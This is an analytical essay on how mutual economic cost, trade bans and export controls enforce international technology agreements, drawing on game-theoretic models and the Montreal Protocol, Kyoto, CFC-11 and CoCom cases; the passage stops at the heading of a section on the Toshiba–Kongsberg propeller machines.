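# Mutual economic cost as a means of enforcing international technology agreements

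## How the cost of breaking an agreement can hold it together

Governments make agreements about technologies that matter for security, health or economic strength. They have agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, to limit uranium enrichment, and to keep advanced machine tools from a rival. Under such an agreement, a government gives up something it could have had, so it has a reason to cheat. Defection is the usual word for breaking an agreement, openly or in secret, or leaving it to gain an advantage.

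Firms face the same temptation when they sign a contract, but they have courts. If a supplier takes the money and ships nothing, a judge can order damages and officials can collect them. International tribunals have no police force to compel an unwilling government. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, points out that no world government can force a country to join a treaty, or to comply once it has joined. Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, distinguishes treaties from lawful contracts between firms on this basis. A treaty has to be a self-enforcing agreement, one that each party keeps out of its own interest.

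Trust, verification and enforcement are distinct, though diplomats often talk about them as degrees of one thing. Trust is the expectation that the other side will keep its word whether or not it would benefit from cheating. Verification means checking, by inspection, measurement or intelligence, whether the parties keep the agreement. Enforcement is whatever makes a party better off keeping the agreement than breaking it. If inspectors find a hidden factory, they have verified a breach, but the party that built it may still have gained from doing so. Even a government ready to impose a severe penalty may never learn that a breach has occurred.

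Mutual economic cost, a means of enforcement, is the economic loss that each party can expect if the agreement breaks down. This loss has three sources. A country that defects may forfeit the benefits of the agreement itself, such as supplies, technology or the other side's restraint. It may lose trade outside the agreement because foreign governments or firms no longer want to deal with it. Other governments may also impose sanctions, which are penalties that restrict trade, finance or aid in order to change a government's conduct. The agreement's benefits tend to end more or less automatically when the agreement does, whereas sanctions require other governments to act and usually cause them economic losses too.

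Mutual economic cost is an attractive means of enforcement because inspection of strategic technology is hard to negotiate. Few governments want foreigners walking through their laboratories, chip plants or military sites. If a breach would be ruinous anyway, the parties may be able to accept less inspection, and they can partly calculate how much less.

### When keeping an agreement pays

Suppose a government could gain G by defecting. If the others notice and punish the breach, it will lose L in every following year. Let p be the chance that they do both. Future losses weigh less than present ones, and the discount factor δ measures by how much: with δ = 0.9, a loss of 1 next year counts as 0.9 today, a loss the year after as 0.81, and so on. A government that simply weighs gains against expected losses will comply if

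G ≤ p × (δL + δ²L + δ³L + …)

If the losses continue forever, the sum in brackets equals δL / (1 − δ). For a gain of 10, a loss of 2 a year starting next year, and a discount factor of 0.9, the table shows what the threatened losses are worth at the time of the decision and how likely detection and punishment must be to deter a violation.

| Yearly loss | When it falls | Worth today | Lowest p that deters |
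|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | every year from next year on | 18 | 0.56 |
| 2 | next year and the three after it | 6.2 | none |
| 4 | next year and the three after it | 12.4 | 0.81 |
| 2 | every year, but only from the fourth year on | 13.1 | 0.76 |

Permanent losses deter a government if it thinks it has a little more than an even chance of being caught and punished. The second row shows the effect of substitution, the replacement of a foreign supplier or buyer. If the country needs four years to find other suppliers, the same yearly loss is worth only 6.2, and the government gains by defecting even if it is certain to be punished. In the third row, the other side responds by threatening to end several economic relationships at once if any one commitment is broken, which is called a joint threat. This doubles the yearly loss and restores deterrence, though the partners now have to be fairly sure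 of catching the breach.

The last row reflects Harstad's point that a country that defects can expect the others to keep their promises until they observe what it has done. Three years of concealment delay the losses and raise the required p from 0.56 to 0.76, not counting anything extra the defector gains in the meantime. Harstad also stresses how much depends on the weight governments give to the future. If the discount factor in the example is lowered to 0.8, even permanent losses of 2 a year are worth only 8, which is less than the gain. A leader who expects to be out of office in three years may well discount at about that rate.

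Economic cost can therefore replace some verification, but not all of it. The lowest p that deters equals G divided by the present value of the losses. If the yearly loss rises tenfold, to 20, this threshold falls to about 0.06. It never reaches zero, because a breach that nobody notices brings no losses. The threshold also rises with G. If a government believes that a secret programme would bring a lasting military lead, G is far above 10, and realistic trade losses may not outweigh it. G can also shrink. In Harstad's climate model, a country that has already built up renewable energy gains less from breaking a limit on emissions.

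### Whether anyone would carry out the penalty

The probability p combines the chance that the partners notice a breach with the chance that they punish a breach they have noticed. Suppose they would notice 90% of breaches but punish only 60% of those. Then p is 0.54, just under what the first row of the table requires, so the threatened penalty would not deter a breach even though verification is excellent. The threat lacks credibility, which is the extent to which others believe a country would impose a penalty, given what doing so would cost it.

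Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, point out that carrying out an economic threat usually hurts both sides. A country that stops selling to a customer must find another buyer, and may have to accept a lower price. It has every reason to threaten a severe response before a breach, but once the breach has happened, the threat has failed to deter it and carrying it out only adds a loss. If a cut-off would cost the punisher 1 a year indefinitely, the present value of that loss is 9 at the discount factor used above, and a government considering only this dispute might prefer to complain and carry on trading.

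The three economists propose reputation as the remedy. A great power makes threats against many countries over many years, and if it lets one of them off, the rest will expect the same treatment. Punishing can then be worth 9 or more because it makes every other threat more credible. The argument seems sound for a country with many such relationships to protect. Reputation helps much less where the dispute is seen as a special case, or where the punisher's own exporters and voters feel the loss at once but don't see the gain to its reputation.

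Barrett's theory turns the same problem into a limit on how many countries an agreement can bind. He imagines N identical countries that decide again and again whether to cooperate (by cutting emissions, say) or defect. If z of them cooperate, the payoffs are

defecting country: bz

cooperating country: −c + dz

Here c is the cost to a country of cooperating, b is the benefit each cooperating country brings to a defector, and d is the benefit it brings to a cooperator. Barrett assumes that c > d ≥ b > 0 and that the total payoff rises with every country that cooperates. In a single round, each country does better by defecting whatever the others do, although all would prefer that all cooperate.

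In the two-country case with b = d = 3 and c = 4, each country gets −4 + 6 = 2 if both cooperate. If only one defects, it gets 3 in that round and the other gets −1. To deter this, Barrett uses the Getting-Even rule, under which a country that cheated must cooperate alone for as many rounds as it cheated, while the other defects. The wronged country gets 3 in each of these rounds, but would get only 2 if it forgave the cheat. It therefore prefers to punish, and the agreement holds because the other country knows this.

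Now add a third country. Full cooperation gives each of them −4 + 9 = 5. If one cheats and then does its penance, the two others get 3 apiece for as long as they punish, and could have 5 apiece by letting the matter drop. Since diplomats can meet and talk, Barrett reasons, they will let it drop, and a government that foresees this has little to fear from cheating. In general the punishers get b while they punish and −c + dN if they go back to full cooperation, so the threat is credible only if

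N ≤ (b + c) / d

With these figures the limit is 7/3, so at most two countries can sustain full cooperation. A harsher rule, under which every country vows to defect forever after a single breach, does not help, because they will all want to renegotiate as soon as a breach occurs. Barrett also proves that a milder rule, under which only some countries punish a breach, cannot sustain full cooperation among more than two.

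The number of countries that can sustain full cooperation depends on the problem. With b = d = 1 and c = 149, as many as 150 countries can do so, but each spends 149 to receive 150, a net gain of only 1. Under the earlier figures, each of 150 cooperating countries would gain 446, but at most two countries could sustain full cooperation. Barrett concludes that countries can sustain deep cooperation, which greatly improves on what each would do alone, only when there are few of them.

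The legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes argued in the 1990s that states mostly keep their treaties, rarely because of sanctions, and credited a norm of compliance. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that compliance looks good because most treaties require little. Barrett accepts the norm for the sake of argument and assumes that every signatory keeps its word. When five countries with the payoffs above choose whether to sign, two sign and cooperate, for a payoff of 2 each, while the other three stay out and collect 6 each. No norm obliges a sovereign state to sign, so free-riding remains even when nobody cheats. I find this more persuasive as a warning about large treaties than as a verdict on the compliance debate, which Barrett says he cannot settle.

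The model assumes that all countries are alike and that cooperation benefits every one of them, so the only way to punish one country is to stop cooperating, which hurts the rest as well. Trade, by contrast, can be withheld from a single country while the agreement continues among the others. Barrett notes that linking a treaty to trade therefore widens the choice of punishments, and he credits the threat of trade sanctions with deterring free riders under the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty. The punishing countries still lose the value of that trade, so the credibility test still applies, though with different gains and losses. Agreements between two great powers pass this test in Barrett's model, where two countries can always sustain full cooperation if they care enough about the future.

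### Joint threats and the inputs that make them work

*A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) uses a model of a hegemon to explain which trade is worth threatening. It defines a hegemon as a country that can coordinate threats across many economic relationships, and gives the United States and China as examples.

The model assumes that contracts are only partly enforceable. A firm orders inputs from suppliers in two sectors, who either refuse the order or accept it and deliver. The firm then either pays or keeps the goods without paying, in which case the suppliers recover only part of the debt. The firm has a reason to pay because suppliers it has cheated will never sell to it again. If each sector acts alone, the firm weighs the gain from not paying one sector against the future value of that sector's input. If the sectors make a joint threat, a firm that cheats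 either one loses future inputs from both.

A hypothetical example shows why that matters. Suppose the firm's future business is worth 20 today if it can buy both inputs, 15 if it can buy only one (each can partly replace the other), and nothing if it can buy neither. The firm gains 7 from each sector it cheats. If only the cheated sector stops supplying it, the firm gains 7 and loses 5 by cheating one sector. It would therefore cheat, and suppliers who foresee this refuse such a large order. If both sectors stop supplying it when either is cheated, the firm would lose everything by cheating one, so if it cheats at all it may as well cheat both. It would then gain 14 but lose 20, so it pays its bills. The threat also leaves the firm better off, because suppliers are willing to sell it more.

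In the table's worked example, the joint threat doubled the loss and left the gain at 10. But a party that expects to lose every relationship for breaking one commitment has no reason to keep the others, so its gain can rise too. If breaking the second commitment brings in more than 2.4, the total gain exceeds 12.4 and deterrence fails again. Joint threats work best where the target values the added relationship but would gain little by breaking the commitment attached to it, or where the relationships can replace each other, so that the target could bear losing one but not all of them.

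The hegemon wants something in return for supplying this discipline. It offers the target a bargain that combines the joint threat with demands, such as a payment, a political concession, or a promise to stop buying from a rival. The target accepts only if it does at least as well under the bargain as without it. Clayton and colleagues call this the participation constraint, and it caps what the hegemon can ask. By this account, foreign banks obey American sanctions that have no force in their own countries because their American business is worth more to them than the customers they must drop. Clayton and colleagues also prove that the hegemon never does worse by combining every threat available to it, since a larger joint threat leaves more room for demands. For a technology agreement, the cap matters most, because a limit that costs the target more than the relationship is worth will drive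 it away.

An input is useful for threats if many producers need it, it adds a lot of value, and it has no good substitute. Some goods have these properties because they are physically scarce, such as oil, gas and rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons and processed mostly in China. Other inputs, such as the dollar-based payment system, gain these properties through scale. The strength of a threat also depends on how much of the supply a country controls. A country that controls one source of natural gas can threaten very little if buyers can turn to another, but a threat covering all the sources would be severe.

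The 2025 article by Clayton and colleagues puts a formula on the size of the loss. If a hegemon cuts off goods that make up a share Ω of a country's spending on inputs, the loss is proportional to

[1 / (σ − 1)] × ln[1 / (1 − Ω)]

where σ, which must exceed 1 here, measures how easily one input replaces another. Raising the share from a tenth to a half makes the loss about 6.6 times as large. Raising σ from 2 to 5 cuts it to a quarter. Large economies come off lightly because they buy so much from themselves. The authors' example of a threat that depends on σ is the Dutch company ASML's machines for printing advanced chips: withholding them from China hurts only as long as China can neither buy nor build something close. A country that sees such a threat coming can also move production home beforehand, and the loss shrinks before anyone has imposed it.

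Both pieces cover the size of penalties more than the detection of cheating. The 2026 model assumes full information, so no breach in it can stay secret. Punishment is also easy for the model's suppliers, since a supplier who expects not to be paid loses nothing by refusing an order, but a government that forbids its firms to sell to a customer who can pay gives up revenue.

### Equal and unequal dependence

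So far, only one side has threatened the other. An agreement between rivals has to deter both from breaking it, so it matters how dependence is divided between them. Dependence here means reliance on another country's goods, technology, market or finance that cannot soon be replaced. Suppose, as before, that breaking the agreement brings a gain of 10, losses are permanent and the discount factor is 0.9, and that p is 0.8 for both sides. If a rupture would cost each country 1.75 a year, each faces an expected loss of 12.6 and complies. If the total stays the same but one country would lose 3 a year and the other 0.5, the more dependent country faces an expected loss of 21.6 and still complies. The other faces an expected loss of 3.6, which is less than the gain of 10, so it has an incentive to break the agreement.

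The economist Albert Hirschman built a theory of power on this asymmetry in his 1945 book *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*. According to the 2025 article, he was responding to the economic pressure that Germany put on its neighbours before the Second World War. A trade flow that supplies half of a small country's imports may be a negligible share of its large neighbour's trade. Both countries gain from the trade, but only the large one can consider stopping it. The economic historian Barry Eichengreen describes Hirschman's "influence effect" as the way a dominant state can arrange its trade so that disruption hurts its partners. Hirschman also devised an index of how concentrated a country's trade is, because he reasoned that concentration makes a country dependent. Economists now mostly use the index to measure competition between firms.

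Hirschman's asymmetry also affects credibility. Others believe the less dependent country when it threatens to cut off trade, because it would lose little by doing so, but they doubt the same threat from the more dependent country, which would hurt itself most. Equal dependence removes that advantage, but it leaves each side with a great deal to lose, both by defecting and by punishing the other's defection. These potential losses make a large breach unlikely, but they might also deter a country from punishing a small one.

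Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, argue that globalisation has routed trade and finance through a few hubs, mostly in rich countries and above all in the United States. Banks and firms prefer to connect to hubs that are already well connected, because that is cheaper and everyone else is there. Outsiders therefore find it very hard to move the traffic elsewhere. Political scientists had long expected globalisation to make countries' dependence on each other more equal. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, for example, argued that these networks would have several centres, and that unequal dependence would fade as gaps in the networks filled.

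A state with legal authority over a hub can read the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. More broadly, a chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that one government can close it. In the compliance condition, reading the traffic raises p and shutting others out raises L. SWIFT, the Belgian-based messaging service through which banks arrange international transfers, has served both purposes. According to Lawfare, the United States used SWIFT's data to trace terrorist funding after the September 2001 attacks, and in 2012 the United States and Europe pressed SWIFT to cut off Iranian banks.

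A state that controls the hub of a network also needs domestic institutions that let it use that control. Farrell and Newman found that in internet communications, American agencies could oblige companies to hand over information, but the United States lacked the domestic institutions to order that other countries be cut off from the network. The argument also does not cover goods that many suppliers sell on an open market. Where it does apply, one state can both watch for defection and punish it, and the others cannot do either in return.

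Weaker countries also need a reason to stay connected at all. After 1945, part of the reason, according to Frieden's (2026) *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics*, was that the United States built multilateral institutions that committed it not to exploit its position unduly, which made taking part worthwhile for other countries. Frieden adds that the current Trump administration appears to think this system does not serve American interests well enough. If the United States drops those commitments, its partners have more reason to look for other suppliers and banks, and each one they find reduces the harm the United States can threaten them with later.

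## The Montreal Protocol and its ban on trade with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol is the 1987 treaty under which governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Firms used CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol cans and insulating foam. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, explained how these gases could break down ozone in the stratosphere. That ozone shields people from ultraviolet light, which can cause skin cancer and cataracts. The treaty at first required members to freeze their consumption at the 1986 level and then halve it by 1998 (treaty text published by Britain's foreign ministry, FCDO, 1990). Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the cut into a complete ban and added more chemicals (Dugoua, 2021, *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*).

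Every country had a reason to leave CFC cuts to the others. The ozone layer protects a country whether or not it has given up CFCs, so a government that stayed out of the treaty would benefit from other countries' cuts and keep its cheap refrigerants. It might also gain business, because production that members closed down could reopen in countries outside the treaty, which economists call leakage. India at first resisted joining and planned to make and use more CFCs, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

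### What Article 4 prohibits

The negotiators answered with Article 4, which restricts members' trade with countries that have not joined. Its first requirement, in the 1987 wording, was that each member ban imports of the chemicals themselves from those countries within a year of the treaty's entry into force (United Nations Environment Programme [UNEP], *Article 4*).

From 1993, the treaty also restricted exports to outsiders. Developing countries in the treaty could not sell them the chemicals at all, while industrialised members faced an accounting rule, which East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), printed with the rest of the text. The treaty limits a country's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. A member that made 100 tonnes and exported 20 therefore counted as consuming 80. From 1993, it could no longer subtract exports to non-parties,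 so if all 20 tonnes went to them, it counted as consuming 100 and had less of its allowance left for use at home. The later version of UNEP's *Article 4* replaces this rule with an export ban for all members.

The ban was next extended to products that contain the chemicals. In June 1991 the members adopted a list of these products, UNEP's *Annex D*, which covers car air conditioners, refrigerators, freezers, non-medical aerosols, portable fire extinguishers, insulation boards and pre-polymers (ingredients for plastic foam). Members that did not object to the list had to ban imports of these goods from outsiders within a year after it took effect. For a country hoping to export refrigerators, this could matter more than the ban on the chemicals themselves.

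Negotiators had also considered a trade ban on products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. A customs officer can find CFCs in a refrigerator but can't tell whether a circuit board was cleaned with them. The members concluded in UNEP's *Decision V/17* that such a ban was not feasible, and they never adopted one.

Under Article 4, members must also discourage exports of CFC technology to outsiders and give no new subsidies, aid or credit for exporting CFC plants to them. Equipment for recycling the chemicals or developing alternatives is exempt. Trade with a non-party is also exempt if the members find that the country fully complies with the limits and it has reported its data. A country could therefore avoid the penalty without joining, but only if it made the required cuts.

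### Why the threat was believable

A penalty usually also hurts the countries imposing it, but Article 4 largely avoids this problem. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) explains that if members had kept trading with outsiders, CFC production would have moved abroad and undone the cuts they were paying for. Banning the trade prevented this, so members had their own reason to carry out the threat. Their manufacturers also had reason to want the ban enforced, since they would otherwise have competed with firms that faced no limits.

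A trade ban by three small countries, however, would put little pressure on outsiders. Under UNEP's *Article 16*, the treaty could enter into force on 1 January 1989 only if at least 11 states or regional organisations had ratified it and together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled substances. The treaty therefore bound no country, and required no trade restrictions, until the group was large enough that exclusion from its market would be a serious loss.

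*The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements* (Barrett, 1997) models this combination. In this model, a credible threat of trade sanctions may sustain full cooperation, provided a minimum participation clause coordinates governments. Every country then joins, so no trade is restricted. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) presents a later model that shows what the clause contributes.

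Take eleven identical countries and some invented figures. A country saves 3 by not making the cuts. As an outsider it loses 0.6 for each member that restricts its trade, while a member gains 0.1 from each outsider it restricts. If k of the other ten countries have joined, the eleventh gains this much by joining too:

0.6k + 0.1(10 − k) − 3

With no other members, a country would lose 2 by joining. With four it breaks even, and with ten it gains 3. There are therefore two stable outcomes, everybody outside the treaty or everybody inside, and the tipping point between them is four members. If the treaty binds nobody until six countries have ratified, an early ratifier no longer risks making the cuts almost alone. Once six are bound, each remaining country gains at least 1 by joining.

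The incentive to join has to come from trade, and the trade ban works only if being shut out costs a country more than making the cuts. According to the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, a minimum participation clause coordinates countries but gives them little incentive to join, because membership usually ends up well above the minimum.

Outsiders might also retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg show that the ability to retaliate makes the tipping point less reliable and in some cases stops the threat from working. In their laboratory experiment, groups voted on whether to tie trade to a shared benefit. When the link needed a majority large enough to pass the tipping point, groups attempted it less often than when one player's vote was enough, but they were more likely to coordinate successfully and did better overall. In *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade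 Sanctions on Free Riders?*, Eichner and Pethig (2015) drop the assumption that countries are alike and find that an embargo can be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive, depending on how much the countries differ.

### Was it the trade ban?

Twenty-four countries took part in the Montreal Protocol in 1987, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, and every member of the United Nations later ratified it. Wikipedia's article *Montreal Protocol* gives the total as 198 parties, including the European Union. World production of ozone-depleting substances fell from about 1.2 million tons in 1986 to 80,000 in 2006 and 23,000 in 2016, a drop of 98%, according to Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*.

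Barrett reports that members never had to impose the trade restrictions. His theory predicts this, but the same would be true if the threat had been unnecessary. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* summarises the rival explanation, which draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, that reasonable substitutes were available and the benefits of acting exceeded the costs for most countries. DuPont, the leading American producer, had its own reasons to favour a phase-out, since its CFCs had come off patent and no longer earned much, while replacements might. The members also created the Multilateral Fund in 1990, which uses rich countries' contributions to pay developing countries' compliance costs. It had collected $2.27 billion by July 2007.

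Dugoua tested the claim about substitutes by tracking mentions of 14 candidate molecules in American patents and scientific articles, and comparing them with molecules that have similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. Before 1987, few patents or articles mentioned the candidates, and the trend was flat. After the signing, patents mentioning them rose by 400% and articles by 500% relative to the comparison group. A second method, which weights the comparison group to match the earlier trend, gives smaller increases of about 135% and 180%.

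Patents climbed gradually after the signing, which Dugoua takes as evidence that firms had not been keeping finished alternatives secret until the treaty made them valuable. If they had, Dugoua argues, patents would have jumped immediately as competitors rushed to protect their work. Chemists had known the molecules on paper for decades, but firms still had to test their toxicity and adapt equipment to them. Stephen Andersen, who worked on the issue at the US Environmental Protection Agency, remembers industry opposing the treaty until it was signed and disclosing very few alternatives. He told Inside Climate News that after the signing, firms found they could do much more than they had expected. His account fits Dugoua's data, though it also suggests that firms were not starting from nothing.

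So the substitutes were mostly a result of the treaty. That doesn't show that the trade ban persuaded countries to join, since the cuts, the ban and the prospect of new markets all came at once. Ratification dates are better evidence. If countries joined simply because the cuts were cheap for them, one country's decision should have had little effect on another's. If they mainly wanted to free-ride, each new member should have made the rest less eager to join. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation*, used the dates to estimate how countries influenced each other. Barrett and Dannenberg report that Wagner found early ratifications caused others to follow because of the trade restriction. Cheaper substitutes could explain some of the same clustering, since each new member enlarged the market for them.

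The fund cannot explain why the rich countries joined, because they pay for it and it did not exist when the treaty entered into force. For developing countries, the fund's effect is hard to separate from the ban's. India joined in 1992, when its potential export market was shrinking and payments had been promised.

Barrett calls the starting conditions unusually favourable. Ozone loss harmed every country, the costs of replacing CFCs were modest, and the companies that made CFCs were best placed to make their successors. The gain from staying out was therefore small from the start, and the loss from a trade ban could exceed it, as the compliance condition requires. Unusually, the new refrigerants that made exclusion from the CFC trade less harmful also removed the reason for staying out, so the agreement did not weaken as countries stopped depending on that trade.

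### Kyoto, where the penalty was self-inflicted

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had no ban on trade with outsiders. It limited industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012 to an average of about 5% below earlier levels. The United States never ratified it. Canada did, promising a 6% cut from its 1990 emissions, but in 2005 its emissions were 30% above the target and its government had given up on meeting it.

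Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that emitted 100 tonnes over its limit was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period as a penalty. Barrett points out that the country would also have to agree to its own limit for that period, so it could insist on one generous enough to cancel the penalty. It could also exceed its limit again. The penalty was not legally binding either, because that required an amendment the members had not adopted. Canada left the protocol in 2012 without facing any penalty.

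Other members could suspend an offender's right to trade emission permits, but this would have hurt some of them too. Excluding a large seller raises the price for countries that need to buy permits, and excluding a large buyer lowers it for countries that sell them. Barrett contrasts this with a dispute at the World Trade Organization, where the injured party punishes the offender. When the United States kept its 2002 steel tariffs after losing the case, the European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to take effect.

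A copy of Article 4 would not necessarily have made the Kyoto Protocol work. Almost every product causes some emissions, so a trade measure aimed at leakage would have to depend on how each product was made. Article 4's provision of that kind proved unworkable even for CFCs. A cruder, broader ban would cost the countries imposing it far more and might start a trade war.

### CFC-11 and the hidden breach

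Article 4's trade ban penalizes countries for staying out of the treaty, but it does not apply to members that break limits they have accepted. The amended article treats a country as a non-party only for chemicals whose limits it has not accepted. For violations by members, the parties agreed in 1992 on a separate list of responses, ranging from assistance to formal cautions to the suspension of treaty rights, including trade rights. When Russia warned in the 1990s that it would not comply, the other members hinted at trade restrictions, and Russia eventually closed its CFC plants with money from foreign donors.

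CFC-11 posed a harder test than Russia's open breach. Manufacturers once used this gas to make insulating foam, and its production was supposed to have ended worldwide by 2010. Sunlight destroys only about 2% of the CFC-11 in the atmosphere each year. Scientists can use that rate and the measured concentration to calculate how much is being emitted. Some emissions were expected, because old foam and refrigerators leak for decades, but the total should have kept falling.

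Stephen Montzka and colleagues found in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018) that the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere fell only about half as fast after 2012 as before. This implied that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or a quarter, even though countries had reported almost no production since 2006. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which indicated a northern source, and measurements in Hawaii pointed to eastern Asia.

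Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced part of the rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019). They used stations in South Korea and Japan that sample air blowing off the mainland, and ran weather models backwards to see where the polluted air had been. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That accounts for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. The source of the rest is uncertain, partly because much of the world is out of range of any monitoring station. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11.

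The Chinese authorities inspected foam factories, shut illegal plants and prosecuted offenders. By 2019 global emissions had returned to about their 2008–2012 level. The other members asked their scientific panels to investigate, but never cut off China's trade under the treaty.

The threat of a trade penalty had not prevented the breach. About six years passed between the start of the rise in emissions and the first published warning, and the firms that saved money on foam would not have borne the cost of a penalty on China as a whole. Once the measurements were public, the government had little to gain by protecting the firms and risked serious damage to its reputation. It would have had a stronger reason to hide the breach if the plants had served a government programme. The breach was also easier for scientists to detect because CFC-11 escapes into air that other countries can sample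 and stays there for decades.

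## Cold War export controls and the Toshiba–Kongsberg case

The United States and its allies had agreed to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. To do this they used export controls, which ban the sale abroad of listed goods or technology, or require a licence for it. In the 1980s, a Japanese and a Norwegian company sold the Soviet Union machines for making quieter submarine propellers. Like the foam makers who went on using CFC-11, the companies broke limits that their governments had accepted.

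The allies ran these controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which began work in Paris in January 1950. It grew from seven members to 17, including Japan, Australia and most of NATO, before its members abolished it on 31 March 1994, according to Unbound Medicine's *Coordinating Committee on Export Controls (COCOM)*.

CoCom was not based on a treaty. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a study for the US Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment (1979) doubts that the members ever put their understanding in writing. Members had no legal duty to follow CoCom's decisions, and each licensed and policed its own exporters. CoCom had no inspectors. In *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, Wrubel (1989) puts its permanent staff at about a dozen and its annual budget at roughly $500,000.

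Most disputes concerned dual-use goods, civilian products such as computers and jet engines that also have military uses. A government that wanted to allow the sale of an embargoed item had to request an exception, and every other member had to agree. In 1977 CoCom considered 1,087 requests and rejected 31. The United States had objected to 30 of those.

Governments could also avoid a CoCom refusal by not applying for an exception. In 1976 an American company, Cyril Bath, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government first refused, then changed its mind because the Soviets could get such presses from France. CoCom still refused the exception because France had never admitted to its own sales. Wrubel writes that until the Toshiba case, the United States overlooked allied evasions it knew about because it feared that pressure would destroy CoCom.

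### From American aid to American technology

At first the United States could impose a very large penalty. The Battle Act of 1951 denied American aid to any country that allowed the export of embargoed goods to the Communist bloc. In 1949 Western Europe had received about $6.3 billion in aid, more than three times the value of its trade with Eastern Europe. Bown (2023) notes that unanimity was not a problem while the allies depended on this money. By 1955 aid had fallen to $2 billion, most of it military, and trade with the East had risen to nearly $2.5 billion. Comparing aid with trade somewhat overstates the temptation to sell embargoed goods, because a country gains only part of the value of its trade, and the trade included unrestricted goods.

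No president ever cut off aid under the Battle Act. The law allowed aid to continue if stopping it would clearly harm American security, and an exception granted by CoCom gave the president grounds to claim that it would. The Office of Technology Assessment could not tell whether the threat of losing aid had worked or Washington had avoided confrontations. There is good reason to doubt that the threat was credible, because the United States was arming the recipients against the Soviet Union and would have weakened its own defences by stopping.

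The allies also had their own reason to comply. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) explains that NATO's strategy relied on a technological lead over its adversaries. A sale by one member could therefore endanger them all. When the Office of Technology Assessment asked officials in West Germany and France about CoCom in the late 1970s, long after the aid had dwindled, none questioned the need to withhold military technology. They complained about American delays and the range of civilian goods on the list. They also said that companies watched their foreign competitors for illegal sales, which gave CoCom some of the monitoring it otherwise lacked.

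Access to American technology replaced aid as the main source of pressure. Under American law, a French company that had bought a controlled American product needed Washington's permission to resell it. The United States claims the same authority over goods abroad in its present chip controls. Mastanduno (1991), in *The United States Defiant*, describes how the Reagan administration used access to this technology to get CoCom's controls strengthened and to persuade outsiders such as Sweden and Austria to tighten theirs. But new suppliers kept appearing, and each threat to withhold American technology gave customers another reason to depend on it less. By the mid-1980s there was considerable evidence that foreign firms were turning away from American suppliers in the sectors the controls affected most.

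### The Siberian pipeline

In 1982 the Reagan administration used this pressure for a purpose its allies rejected. It had just imposed sanctions over martial law in Poland, and it wanted to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. It banned these sales, including those under contracts already signed, and claimed authority over American-owned subsidiaries in Europe and European companies that used American technology under licence.

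Western European governments protested that this violated international law and interfered in their commercial policy. The United States then imposed sanctions on the companies that did not comply. American firms, which were also losing business, lobbied against the sanctions, and the administration withdrew them.

The European companies stood to lose a lot if they were cut off from American technology, but their governments had not agreed that the pipeline was a danger to be prevented. In Clayton and colleagues' terms, the United States demanded more than the relationship could bear. President Reagan had also lifted an embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1981, so American farmers could sell to a customer that Washington was telling European manufacturers to give up.

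The political scientist Lisa Martin would expect an embargo of this kind to fail. In *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), she asks how one country gets others to join its sanctions. She tests her answer on 99 cases since 1945 and examines four in detail, including the pipeline embargo and the controls on high technology. She concludes that the leading country's commitment must be credible, which depends above all on its willingness to bear heavy costs itself and on the involvement of international institutions.

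Mastanduno's history puts more weight on which goods were controlled. Most CoCom members wanted controls only on items of direct military use. They accepted a broad embargo during the Korean War, and the list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952. After the war they pressed for looser controls, and by July 1958 the list had shrunk to 118 items.

In the 1950s, the United States kept its own controls near their wartime level, but the allies still relaxed theirs. This seems to count against Martin's argument, but American companies had little interest in Eastern markets at the time, so keeping the controls was not very costly. Western Europe had more at stake. In the early 1980s, trade with the East still made up 2–6% of the larger European countries' trade, compared with 1.7% of American exports. And by 1978 the United States, which demanded the strictest embargo, accounted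 for nearly half the exceptions CoCom approved.

Mastanduno's account seems to better explain which goods the allies would agree to withhold, while Martin's helps explain why they resented being asked to withhold more. The pipeline embargo fits both accounts, since the allies did not regard the equipment as military and thought they were paying for an American policy.

Drezner (2000) reports that statistical tests have found either no link or a negative one between the success of sanctions and cooperation among the countries imposing them. That finding concerns sanctions meant to coerce a government into changing its conduct. CoCom instead aimed to keep goods out of Soviet hands, and a single willing seller could defeat that aim even if all the others refused to sell.

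### The propeller machines

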